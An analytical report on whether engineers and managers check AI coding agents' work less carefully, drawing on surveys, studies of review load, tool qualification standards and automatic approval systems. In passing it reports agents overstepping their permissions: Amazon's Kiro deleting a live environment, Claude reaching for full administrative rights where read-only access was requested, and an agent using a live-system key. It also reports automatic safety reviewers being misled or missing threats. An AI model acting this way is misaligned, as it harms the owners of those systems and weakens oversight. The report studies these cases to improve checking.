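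Some Amazon employees say that pressure to use AI has lowered quality. In Ragan's *Amazon’s AI push runs into employee friction*, one says it has led to worse code and more work for everyone. Another employee, Denny, complains about having to vet "half-baked" tools that a manager recommended, which is evidence of extra checking. A developer quoted by Gizmodo says management's message is that speed is the top priority. Amazon replied that the Guardian, which had interviewed the workers, drew broad conclusions from a few interviews, and that teams have a say in how they use AI. The interviews are useful descriptions of the pressure, but they can't show how common it is or how much checking it displaced.

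A target for output seems more likely to reduce checking than a target for AI use. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a mid-sized company whose leaders ordered staff to double throughput with AI. The review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. This is the most direct link between a management target and less human checking, but it concerns only one company, and AI reviewers may have caught some of the problems people would have caught.

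Amazon's memo mentions both token use and counts of code changes and reviews. Counting reviews could encourage careless reviewing, since a reviewer who approves ten changes after a glance would score higher than one who studies three. But nothing published shows that Amazon's engineers rush their reviews in response.

A company could test the link by introducing a target in some teams before others, as the medical-device company did with its revision. It could then plant harmless errors in AI output and compare how many each group caught.

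### More code for the same reviewers

Suppose an engineer at the online shop used to open two pull requests a week and now opens six with an agent's help. The colleague who reviews them still has only two afternoons a week to do it. He can take time from his own work, let changes wait, or review each one more quickly. If their manager has promised customers the extra features, the manager will immediately notice the delays caused by the first two options, while quicker reviews have no visible downside until a defect appears.

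In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a causal theory from practitioners' accounts of this problem. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used LLMs to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 that dealt with code review. The researchers themselves then combined the claims into 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

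In their theory, a heavier review load leads reviewers to examine each change less deeply, so they catch fewer problems. It also tires them and makes them less willing to do the job well, which further reduces depth. Teams can respond by spending a larger share of their time on review, but this also lowers motivation because many developers like reviewing less than coding. The effects can build on one another, since reviewers who skim learn less about the code, which makes their later reviews worse even when they have time.

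Agarwal and colleagues say their theory is proposed but not yet validated. Some of their sources are companies that sell AI coding or review tools, and people who write about code review online may be unusually annoyed or enthusiastic. Repeating a plausible explanation across three thousand documents doesn't make it true, but researchers can use those documents to identify what they should measure.

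The same researchers also found that, in their sample of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by humans. Teams apparently became more willing to review agents' work, even as agents produced more of it. Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

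Both could be true if more changes get reviewed, but less thoroughly. The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no review more independent than that. Agents' code gets less independent review than human code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

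The survey by Newman and colleagues is better evidence about workload, because reviewers reported their own recent experience. The researchers, three of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 there in July and August 2026. The median respondent had ten years' professional experience and spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding also said whether each problem had become more or less common.

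| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
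| A change merged without a review the respondent wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% |

More than a third of respondents often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and many more said this had worsened than said it had improved. Entirely skipping a review they wanted to do was less common, and the increase in skipping could easily be due to chance. So the pressure seems to make reviews shallower more than it makes people skip them.

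Managers are only one source of that pressure. Interviewees also mentioned authors who wanted quick approval, team culture and the wish not to hold up colleagues. Among those who blamed management, one said that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and don't allow time for review. Another mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week", and interviewees thought performance reviews might give such counts more weight. The survey had no question on whether reviewers with merge targets were less thorough than those without, so it can't separate the effect of a target from that of volume alone.

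The figures may also be skewed because only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and frustrated reviewers may have been more willing to respond. Participants were comparing their present work with memories that could be several years old. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, which may explain why they complained about authors more than survey respondents did.

### Does AI help with the extra reviewing?

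Many reviewers respond to the load by using AI themselves. In the same survey, 82% had personally used it for review. Of those who answered a question about relying on it, 46% said they worried at least half the time that this reliance made their own review insufficient.

Worry doesn't prove that the reviews got worse. Most respondents (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had reduced it. A reviewer can reasonably believe that an AI tool catches errors she would have missed and still worry that she has stopped looking for others. As with the radiologists who used AI, the errors to worry about are those the tool doesn't mention, and 54% of respondents said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

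People who used AI review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with their review load than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers with heavy loads turn to AI, rather than because AI adds to the load. Respondents had found useful ways to deal with most of the problems of AI review, such as giving the tool project-specific instructions, but they had found none for over-reliance.

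### Thirty pull requests for six reviewers

A heavy load can leave reviewers little time. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop", meaning low-quality content mass-produced with AI. In one Reddit thread, a developer described a team with six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. Someone in the same thread complained of a huge push for teams to adopt AI coding tools.

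If each pull request needs one reviewer, each person has five to review every day. Based on the survey by Newman and colleagues, each reviewer has roughly six to ten hours a week, or 72 to 120 minutes a day. If each spends 90 minutes a day, the six reviewers have 540 minutes in total.

| Pull requests a day | Minutes each, with one reviewer | Minutes each, with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 27 |
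| 30 | 18 | 9 |
| 60 | 9 | 4.5 |

Eighteen minutes is plenty of time to review a spelling correction, but it allows about two seconds a line for a 500-line change, a limit that some developers in the posts said their reviewers enforce. Another developer described colleagues' AI-written changes of 1,000 to 2,000 lines, which would get between half a second and one second a line. In the same 18 minutes, the reviewer also has to write comments and look at the revised version.

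If the team had 10 pull requests a day before using AI and now has three times as many, it could restore the original 54 minutes per pull request only by tripling the number of reviewers or having each of the six review for four and a half hours a day. A manager who expects three times the output without either change is in effect choosing shorter reviews, perhaps without realising it.

A company can also see more failures from AI-written code without its reviewers lowering their standards, because a higher volume of code lets more errors through even if every review is equally good. In an invented example, one pull request in ten has a serious error, and a 54-minute review catches 60% of those errors. Reviewers who handle 10 pull requests a day would miss an average of 0.4 serious errors a day. If they handled 30 just as thoroughly, they would miss 1.2. If they spent only 18 minutes on each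 and caught 40% of the errors, they would miss 1.8, or four and a half times the original number.

The report of 30 changes a day comes from one anonymous person, who didn't say how large the changes were, how many the team handled before, or whether every change needed a full review. Baltes and colleagues also searched for the phrase "AI slop", so they found people who already had a complaint. Their study describes how developers experience overload but doesn't measure how many teams have it.

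### The exemption at CISA

Executives can weaken a safeguard by exempting themselves from it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the US government's networks. In January 2026, Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded CISA contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked CISA's technology office for special permission to use it.

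None of the documents were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", which means the government considers them sensitive and not for public release. The uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a department review, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The account of the uploads comes from four unnamed officials.

CISA's reply confirmed the exemption. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala that according to CISA the permission was supposed to be "short-term and limited". The permission explains why he could use the tool, but it doesn't settle whether uploading these files was appropriate. Grassley requested the records behind the permission, a list of the documents and the review's findings. He also asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to remove the files. In late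 February 2026, Gottumukkala moved to a post at the department's headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) calls the move the latest shake-up at the agency, so the move isn't clear evidence of a penalty.

The case only partly fits the idea that senior people relax their standards for AI. The department's stated standard was strict enough to block the tool, and its alerts worked. One person got an exception because he asked for it and, presumably, because of his position. The head of an agency might get a similar exception for a file-sharing website, in which case the double standard would be about rank rather than AI. The department lacked a limit on which documents he could upload, and an alert after an upload couldn't undo it.

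One case can't show whether executives are generally laxer than their staff. Finding out would require asking both groups the same questions about the same tools, and treating approved use separately. Otherwise, an executive with an exemption would appear more compliant than an employee who did the same thing without one.

Executives may also influence others by example. Managers at Microsoft seem to have done so with a coding agent, though the evidence covers whether people adopted it, not how carefully they used it. Executives may also encourage heavy use without much experience of it themselves. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and produced five to ten times as much, and said there should be no upper limit. But Huxiu reports that neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was among the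 250 heaviest users on the employee's leaderboard. They can't be faulted for that, since running Meta isn't a programming job, but someone who rarely reviews an agent's code can easily underestimate how long the review takes.

### Are managers accepting a known risk?

A manager who pushes AI tools and tolerates quicker reviews isn't necessarily careless. If Bosworth's engineer really was five times as productive, the gain might justify a few more defects, at least in software where mistakes are easy to fix. Amazon's memo makes the more modest claim that high AI use has gone along with better results so far and that teams not adopting AI are falling behind. But better teams may have adopted AI earlier, so the correlation doesn't show how much AI contributed.

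Managers can only weigh a risk they measure. When Amazon defended its AI tools after the outages, it gave outsiders no data they could use to analyse the causes of incidents, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Counts of tokens and merged changes are easy to produce every week, while the harm from a missed defect may appear months later. A manager who sees only the counts may believe the risk is small because nothing has gone wrong yet, which is how NASA's managers came to accept O-ring damage.

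It also matters who bears the consequences. Baltes and colleagues compare AI slop to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource and everyone suffers when it runs out. Here the resource is reviewers' attention. A manager whose team ships more features gets the credit, while another team may have to review the code or repair it later. A company may be accepting more risk overall than any of its managers would choose if they had to deal with the consequences themselves.

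Still, some companies have become stricter. After the Kiro outage, Amazon required peer review for production access. It also scrapped its leaderboard and adopted a measure intended to count useful code instead of tokens. Amazon's new guidance tells engineers to embrace AI but recognise when it doesn't help, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta, Uber and AT&T have capped employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). They did this to limit spending, not to improve safety, but a cap also removes the incentive to have agents do needless work.

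Managers can also use their influence to increase checking. When Newman and colleagues asked which measures had helped most with review, the most popular answer, which 27% of respondents placed in their top two, was expecting authors to review their own changes before asking a colleague. Having management encourage or reward review was in the top two for 16%, though only 27% of respondents had used that approach or seen anyone use it.

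## Do experts relax with other tools in the same way?

Experts largely do relax with other tools in the same way. Engineers clicked through warnings, copied code they hadn't properly checked and missed errors in review before LLMs were common, so much of the laxness described so far probably isn't specific to AI. People can be stricter with a machine than with a person, especially after seeing it make a mistake. But a coding agent's mistakes are often hard to see, and few workplaces require evidence that such tools are reliable before anyone relies on them.

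### Browser security warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what Firefox and Chrome users did when their browser warned them about a website. The data cover 25.4 million warnings of three kinds. Malware warnings concern sites that spread harmful software, phishing warnings concern sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, and SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity.

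| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six types of warning, users heeded most of those they saw. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but many SSL warnings come from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. Users were more likely to ignore the SSL errors they saw most often. In Chrome, they clicked through 81.8% of warnings about the most common error but 57.4% of those about expired certificates, which were about a third as common. Nearly half of users who clicked through an SSL warning in Chrome did so within 1.5 seconds.

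A coding agent's permission prompts are frequent and usually harmless, which makes them more like SSL warnings than phishing warnings. People would therefore likely approve them out of habit even if they had no special trust in AI.

Technical skill may not have made people more cautious about browser warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People using a test version of Chrome that updates daily clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the ordinary version. But Linux users clicked through fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt also assumed, without checking, that people who use test versions are more skilled.

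The study also gives a reason to be cautious about laboratory results. Two earlier experiments with a similar Firefox SSL warning found that 55% to 80% of participants clicked through, far more than the 33% in normal use. In one of them, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. The test setting may also have influenced the hired testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

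### Copied code, dependencies and human review

Programmers also relied on code from strangers long before LLMs could write it for them. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from the question-and-answer site. They found some in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, or roughly 196,000 apps, contained at least one insecure piece. The study can't show whether the developers skipped checking the code or read it and missed the weakness, and many of them may not have been experienced.

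In the forum thread *Is AI risky for engineering work?*, one participant compares trusting LLMs to blindly trusting answers on Stack Exchange, and describes losing weeks of work by relying on results in published papers without testing them.

Most software also depends on open-source libraries, packages of code that other people write and maintain. *Do developers update their library dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 4,600 GitHub projects and found that 81.5% kept outdated libraries. When the researchers contacted developers whose projects used libraries with known security flaws, 69% of those who responded said they hadn't known about them. Keeping an old library can be sensible, since an update may break something, but developers who didn't know about a flaw couldn't have weighed its risk.

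Reviewers missed serious errors in human code as well. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. Many who initially missed the flaw found it once the researchers warned them it was there, so they evidently knew how to spot it but had not looked for it. Another 60 participants (41%) still couldn't find it after the warning, which suggests they lacked knowledge more than care.

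These studies show that people are lax even without AI, but not that they are as lax as they are with it, because none compares how the same engineers check an LLM's code, a copied answer and a new library. The consequences also differ, since an agent can run commands by itself, while a copied function does nothing until someone runs it.

### People who are stricter with machines

Other experiments found that people trusted tools too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model. In the first of five studies, 361 participants used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Some had first seen 15 practice forecasts by the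 model, by themselves or by both, alongside the true results. A control group saw none.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more on average ($1.78 against $1.38). Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Participants who had seen their own mistakes were also less confident in their own forecasts (2.47 against 2.70), but this difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

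The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. They turned away from the model because it made mistakes, even though human forecasts had nearly twice as much error. Someone who treated coding agents this way would go back to writing everything by hand after one bad function, even if her own code contained more bugs.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied advice from sources whose record people had not seen. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

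weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. So someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found the aversion after people had seen the model make mistakes. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, when participants had no information about past performance, 88% chose a model's estimate over another person's, and 66% chose it over their own.

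Experts behaved differently from the public when Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals preferred their own judgment and gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

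### Why this wariness may not extend to coding agents

Those professionals had answered the question before they saw any advice, so they could compare the advice with their own answer and keep that answer without further work. An engineer who asks an agent for a refund function usually has no version of her own. If she rejects the agent's code, she has to write the function herself or ask again, so she may not rewrite much of it even if she is as confident in her own judgment as those professionals were.

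Participants in the forecasting experiments also learned the true result after each practice forecast, so they could see how far off the model had been. An engineer isn't told the correct refund for every order, so if the agent's function has a defect that her tests don't catch, she sees them pass and nothing reduces her confidence. In the experiment with 36 programmers, participants seemed more alert immediately after the agent visibly failed, which fits this explanation, although the sample was small.

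Engineers can also correct an agent's mistakes. Dietvorst's team later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. An engineer who edits an agent's code or tells it to try again has even more control, so she may see an error as part of the process rather than a reason to stop using the tool. That would be reasonable if she finds most of the errors. But feeling in control could also make her confident in code that still has errors she hasn't found. Nobody appears to have tested whether the forecasting result applies to coding agents.

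### Tools that must earn trust formally

In some industries, engineers can't rely on a tool just because it has worked well so far. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, they must assess whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the product or hide an existing one, and they must do this for each way they use the tool. If it could, they must also assess how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the error.

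The answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. At level 1 the tool needs no further approval, because either its errors can't affect safety or the process is very likely to catch them. At levels 2 and 3 the company must qualify the tool, for example by testing it extensively for the intended use.

Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, give the example of a compiler. If a compiler bug damages the product's code, tests that compare the product's output with known correct answers will probably expose it. But the same compiler also builds the test program, and if the bug damages that instead, a faulty product could pass. The same danger exists when one LLM writes both the refund function and its tests.

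The researchers analysed 136 distinct uses of 37 tools at a company developing automotive software. Initially, 11 of the tools needed qualification, but only one did after the company added checks and restrictions. Many of these took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log of the settings passed to the compiler. Four of the five authors worked for Validas, which developed the software for this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in showing that it saved work. Still, the case illustrates that even in safety-critical work, trust in a conventional tool often rests on the checks around it rather than on proof that the tool is reliable.

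Aviation has five levels of tool qualification, which depend on how engineers use a tool and what its errors could affect, according to *AMC 20-115D* (2017) from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA. *ESBMC* (2026) surveys a program that uses mathematical methods to find errors in software. It says that to qualify the program, developers would need a document defining what it should do and what it doesn't cover, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to ensure that engineers used only the qualified version. Each release that changed the program's capabilities might need to be qualified again.

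An LLM fits this process badly because it has no complete specification, its answers vary and its provider may replace the model often. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation from the software company Wind River, Charrier (2026) adds that it may be impossible to estimate how many errors an AI tool will miss or to explain its decisions, and concludes that a human has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

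Thomas and Wagner (2026) compare LLMs with conventional engineering tools more directly in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE. They classify uses of an LLM by its autonomy, the potential impact and how easily people can observe its output. Impact and observability resemble the two questions in ISO 26262. Autonomy matters more for an LLM than for a compiler because an LLM agent can choose its own steps. An agent that drafts a safety requirement for an engineer to read has little autonomy and its output is easy to observe, whereas one that changes a live system overnight may have a lot of autonomy and leave people little to examine in time. Thomas and Wagner warn against both rejecting LLM tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

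Engineers can use an LLM under the existing rules by restricting its role. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe a tool at the chip company NVIDIA that reviews requirements for automotive software. It can flag problems but can't edit the requirements, and engineers must not use it as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Di Miscio and Saracino accept that the tool's errors could affect safety but expect it to receive confidence level 1 because other checks should catch those errors.

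That classification depends partly on people continuing to do those checks. If engineers start to treat an empty list of findings as proof that the requirements are sound, they are less likely to catch errors that the LLM misses, and level 1 may no longer be justified. Di Miscio and Saracino recognise the danger of complacency. They tune the tool to raise too many alarms rather than too few, arguing that an unnecessary review takes little effort. But the browser study suggests that frequent false alarms are also risky, because people stop reading them.

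Regulators are applying much the same principle to AI as to other tools. EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. More specific rules are coming. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

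Most software companies have no such process for any tool. The engineer at the online shop never formally assessed her compiler, so using a coding agent without an assessment isn't in itself a double standard. But she had good informal reasons to trust the compiler, which behaves predictably and has many users who could notice and report a fault. To trust an agent as much, she would need other evidence or more checks on its output.

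### What could make AI tools a special case

Coding agents have four features that might make people relax more than they would with other tools, but the effect of these features on checking is mostly conjecture.

Conversation may encourage people to treat an agent as a colleague, though this is conjecture. An agent explains its work, answers objections and apologises, so an engineer might assume that it would also mention its doubts, as a good colleague would. Some evidence suggests otherwise, since reviewers on GitHub asked agents fewer questions than they asked people and more often just told them what to change. Researchers could test the idea by giving engineers the same code and explanation, either in a chat or as a plain report, and comparing how many defects each group finds.

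Agents also commonly inherit the permissions of the person who starts them, as ordinary scripts do. Inherited permissions can turn a mistake into serious damage, as they did when Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live environment. An engineer can read a script before she runs it, but an agent decides what to do as it runs, so the same permissions expose her to actions nobody planned. It is still conjecture that people grant agents wider access than they would give a script or a new employee.

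People can start using an AI tool without going through procurement, in which a company examines a product and its supplier before buying. Perhaps nobody then asks what data the tool can reach or who is responsible for its mistakes. EASA advises aviation authorities to find out where people already use AI in safety-related work, including within the authorities themselves, which suggests that the authorities may not know. The idea that skipping procurement makes AI tools less safe than other tools is conjecture. Developers have also long added open-source libraries without asking a purchasing department, and large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft officially provide coding agents to their staff.

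Finally, people use one tool for both trivial and critical tasks, as Sonar's survey showed. Habits from the trivial tasks plausibly carry over, though this is conjecture. An engineer who has spent the morning accepting an agent's charts unread might only glance at its refund code in the afternoon, because the window, the prompts and the tone of the answers are the same. Email and spreadsheets also serve both kinds of task, but they don't write payment code. ISO 26262 requires each use of a tool to be assessed separately, so a good record in one use doesn't automatically justify relying on the tool in another.

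## When is less human checking a sound decision?

A check pays when the harm it prevents, on average, costs more than the check does:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the work contains a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. So an engineer who distrusts an agent can still be right to skip a check if an error would do little harm or if she would probably miss it.

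### What a check is worth

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions contain a harmful error and a person checking them catches 14% of those errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's hired testers refused dangerous commands. If an error would cost $50,000, checking an action is worth up to 0.005 × 0.14 × $50,000 = $35, or 21 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If an error would cost $500, a check is worth up to $0.35, or 13 seconds.

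| | p | d | L | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5% | 14% | $50,000 | $35 |
| Better model | 0.1% | 14% | $50,000 | $7 |
| Restricted environment | 0.5% | 14% | $500 | $0.35 |
| Better check | 0.5% | 89% | $50,000 | $222.50 |

Checking is less worthwhile when the model is better or its environment is restricted. A more effective check justifies more spending, but if that check is automatic and runs first, it leaves little for a person to find. In Anthropic's study, testers refused only 6 of 1,053 commands that the automatic classifier would have allowed. At that rate, a person's check after the classifier's is worth $1.42 rather than $35.

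The formula has limits. Someone who checks for longer usually catches more errors, so d depends partly on c. L has to include customers' losses, which an engineer can easily leave out. A company that could not survive one very large loss should spend more on preventing it than the average alone would justify.

### Wrong estimates of loss and error rates

Experts can apply this reasoning correctly and still go wrong because they underestimate L. Koul and colleagues describe a second near miss by the Thoughtworks team that an AI tool had advised to make a storage area public. The team was expanding a prototype for making marketing videos, and a service account (an account that software uses) received a role that let it reach databases far beyond the task. An error in the task itself might have meant a bad video, but an attacker who took over the account could have moved through an entire cloud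 workspace. The team noticed the problem before running the code.

In a similar case that Anthropic reports among its own staff, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. An engineer who matches her checking to the possible loss will check far too little if she thinks she is risking $500 when she is really risking $50,000.

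The other common mistake is to assume that p is the same for hard tasks as for easy ones. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 0.1% of the variable names it changes but in 5% of its changes to refund rules. With the same d and a $50,000 loss, a check is worth $7 for the first kind of change and $350 for the second. Someone who learned to trust the agent on variable names would check the refund rules far too little.

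The chance of catching an error also varies greatly from task to task, as it did for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested. When an error is likely but rereading the code is unlikely to catch it, the engineer needs a different check, such as comparing refunds with payment records.

### Where developers draw the line

Some practitioners weigh risks in much the same way as the formula. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, normally lets Claude Code's automatic check approve actions, but he verifies each one himself when he works on production infrastructure. He told Anthropic that he weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be" (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

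*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 448 developers at Microsoft. They described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three LLMs sorted the 1,535 answers by how much AI autonomy the developer accepted in each. Two researchers recoded a sample, and their codes closely matched those of the LLMs.

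In 74% of the answers, developers wanted at least the right to approve AI's work before it took effect. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless a developer vetoed it, and in 16%, they would let it act with minimal human involvement. The answers varied greatly with the type of work.

| Type of work | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with writing and fixing code |
|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | 67% higher |
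| Infrastructure and operations | No clear difference |
| Design and planning | 58% lower |
| Mentoring, communication, learning and documentation | 67% lower |

If developers followed the formula, they would keep more control over tasks where errors do more harm. How important they considered a task did not predict how much AI autonomy they accepted, but importance doesn't measure the harm an error would do. Some developers did mention that harm. One wanted AI to support design work but not lead it, because mistakes there "can derail entire projects".

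Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even subject to their approval. Developers were more willing to give up the final decision if they found the task demanding, had more AI experience or had a higher tolerance for risk, and less willing if they identified with the task. Years of software experience made no clear difference.

It is partly rational to give up approval of demanding work, since checking it takes more effort. But difficult work may also contain more errors. How strongly developers identify with a task should not affect the decision. A developer who keeps control of the coding she enjoys and delegates the security scans may be giving more weight to her own enjoyment than to her customers' safety.

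These results describe preferences, not behaviour, at one company that strongly encourages AI use. Choudhuri and colleagues had usable answers from fewer than 6% of the 8,000 developers they invited. The factors they measured explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers would accept, while stable differences between individuals explained much more.

### Restricted access and automatic approval

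Restricted access lowers L without requiring anyone's attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines it with an automatic check. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, and a separate model reviews any action that would reach outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720 actions.

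A sandbox works as well on the thousandth action as on the first. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability. That work gives them a reason to allow broad exceptions. A separate test environment also fails if the agent can find a key to the live system, as happened at PocketOS.

Automatic checks raise the chance of catching an error (d) at little cost. OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With a 90% chance of catching an error, a check is worth up to $2.25 when the loss is $500, so an inexpensive automatic check can be worth its cost when a human check is not. OpenAI also found that an AI code reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code.

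These rates come from the companies that sell the tools, and mostly from artificial cases. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier on synthetic threats, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving some commands, and it does not review actions inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

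Automatic checks can also direct human attention to unusual cases. If the checks refuse three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then sees prompts when something is more likely to be wrong.

### Making people think before they approve

Another approach is to make people form their own view before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this "cognitive forcing" on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to do something extra, such as give their own answer first or wait for the suggestion. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient.

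| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people given explanations did worse than people without AI, and forcing closed less than half of that gap. Forcing did not improve results overall, and none of the forcing designs was clearly better than the others. Participants also found the system more complex with forcing. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a design.

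An engineer could use the same idea by working out, before she reads the agent's function, that a €50 coat with 20% and then 10% off should bring a refund of €36. This extrapolates from choosing ingredients to checking code, and it would catch an error only if she picked a case that the function gets wrong.

Reviewing an agent's plan could also focus attention, since one plan replaces many small approvals. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but that doesn't show they find the plans' errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained deliberate errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed,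 some did both and some did neither.

People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes. But neither group did significantly better than people who answered no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions. So there is little reason yet to expect such prompts to help much. Approving a plan also can't prevent harm if the agent later departs from it.

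### Senior sign-off and planted errors

Many organisations rely on a named person's approval. Anthropic advises teams that use its AI reviewer to also require the code owner's approval. *Is Code Review Going Away?*, by the consultancy Convective, recommends automatic checks on every change and one person responsible for the decision to release it. Neither source gives a measured effect for its recommendation. A senior engineer may catch more errors, but only if she examines the work, and her time costs more. Making pilots accountable did not significantly reduce their errors in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues.

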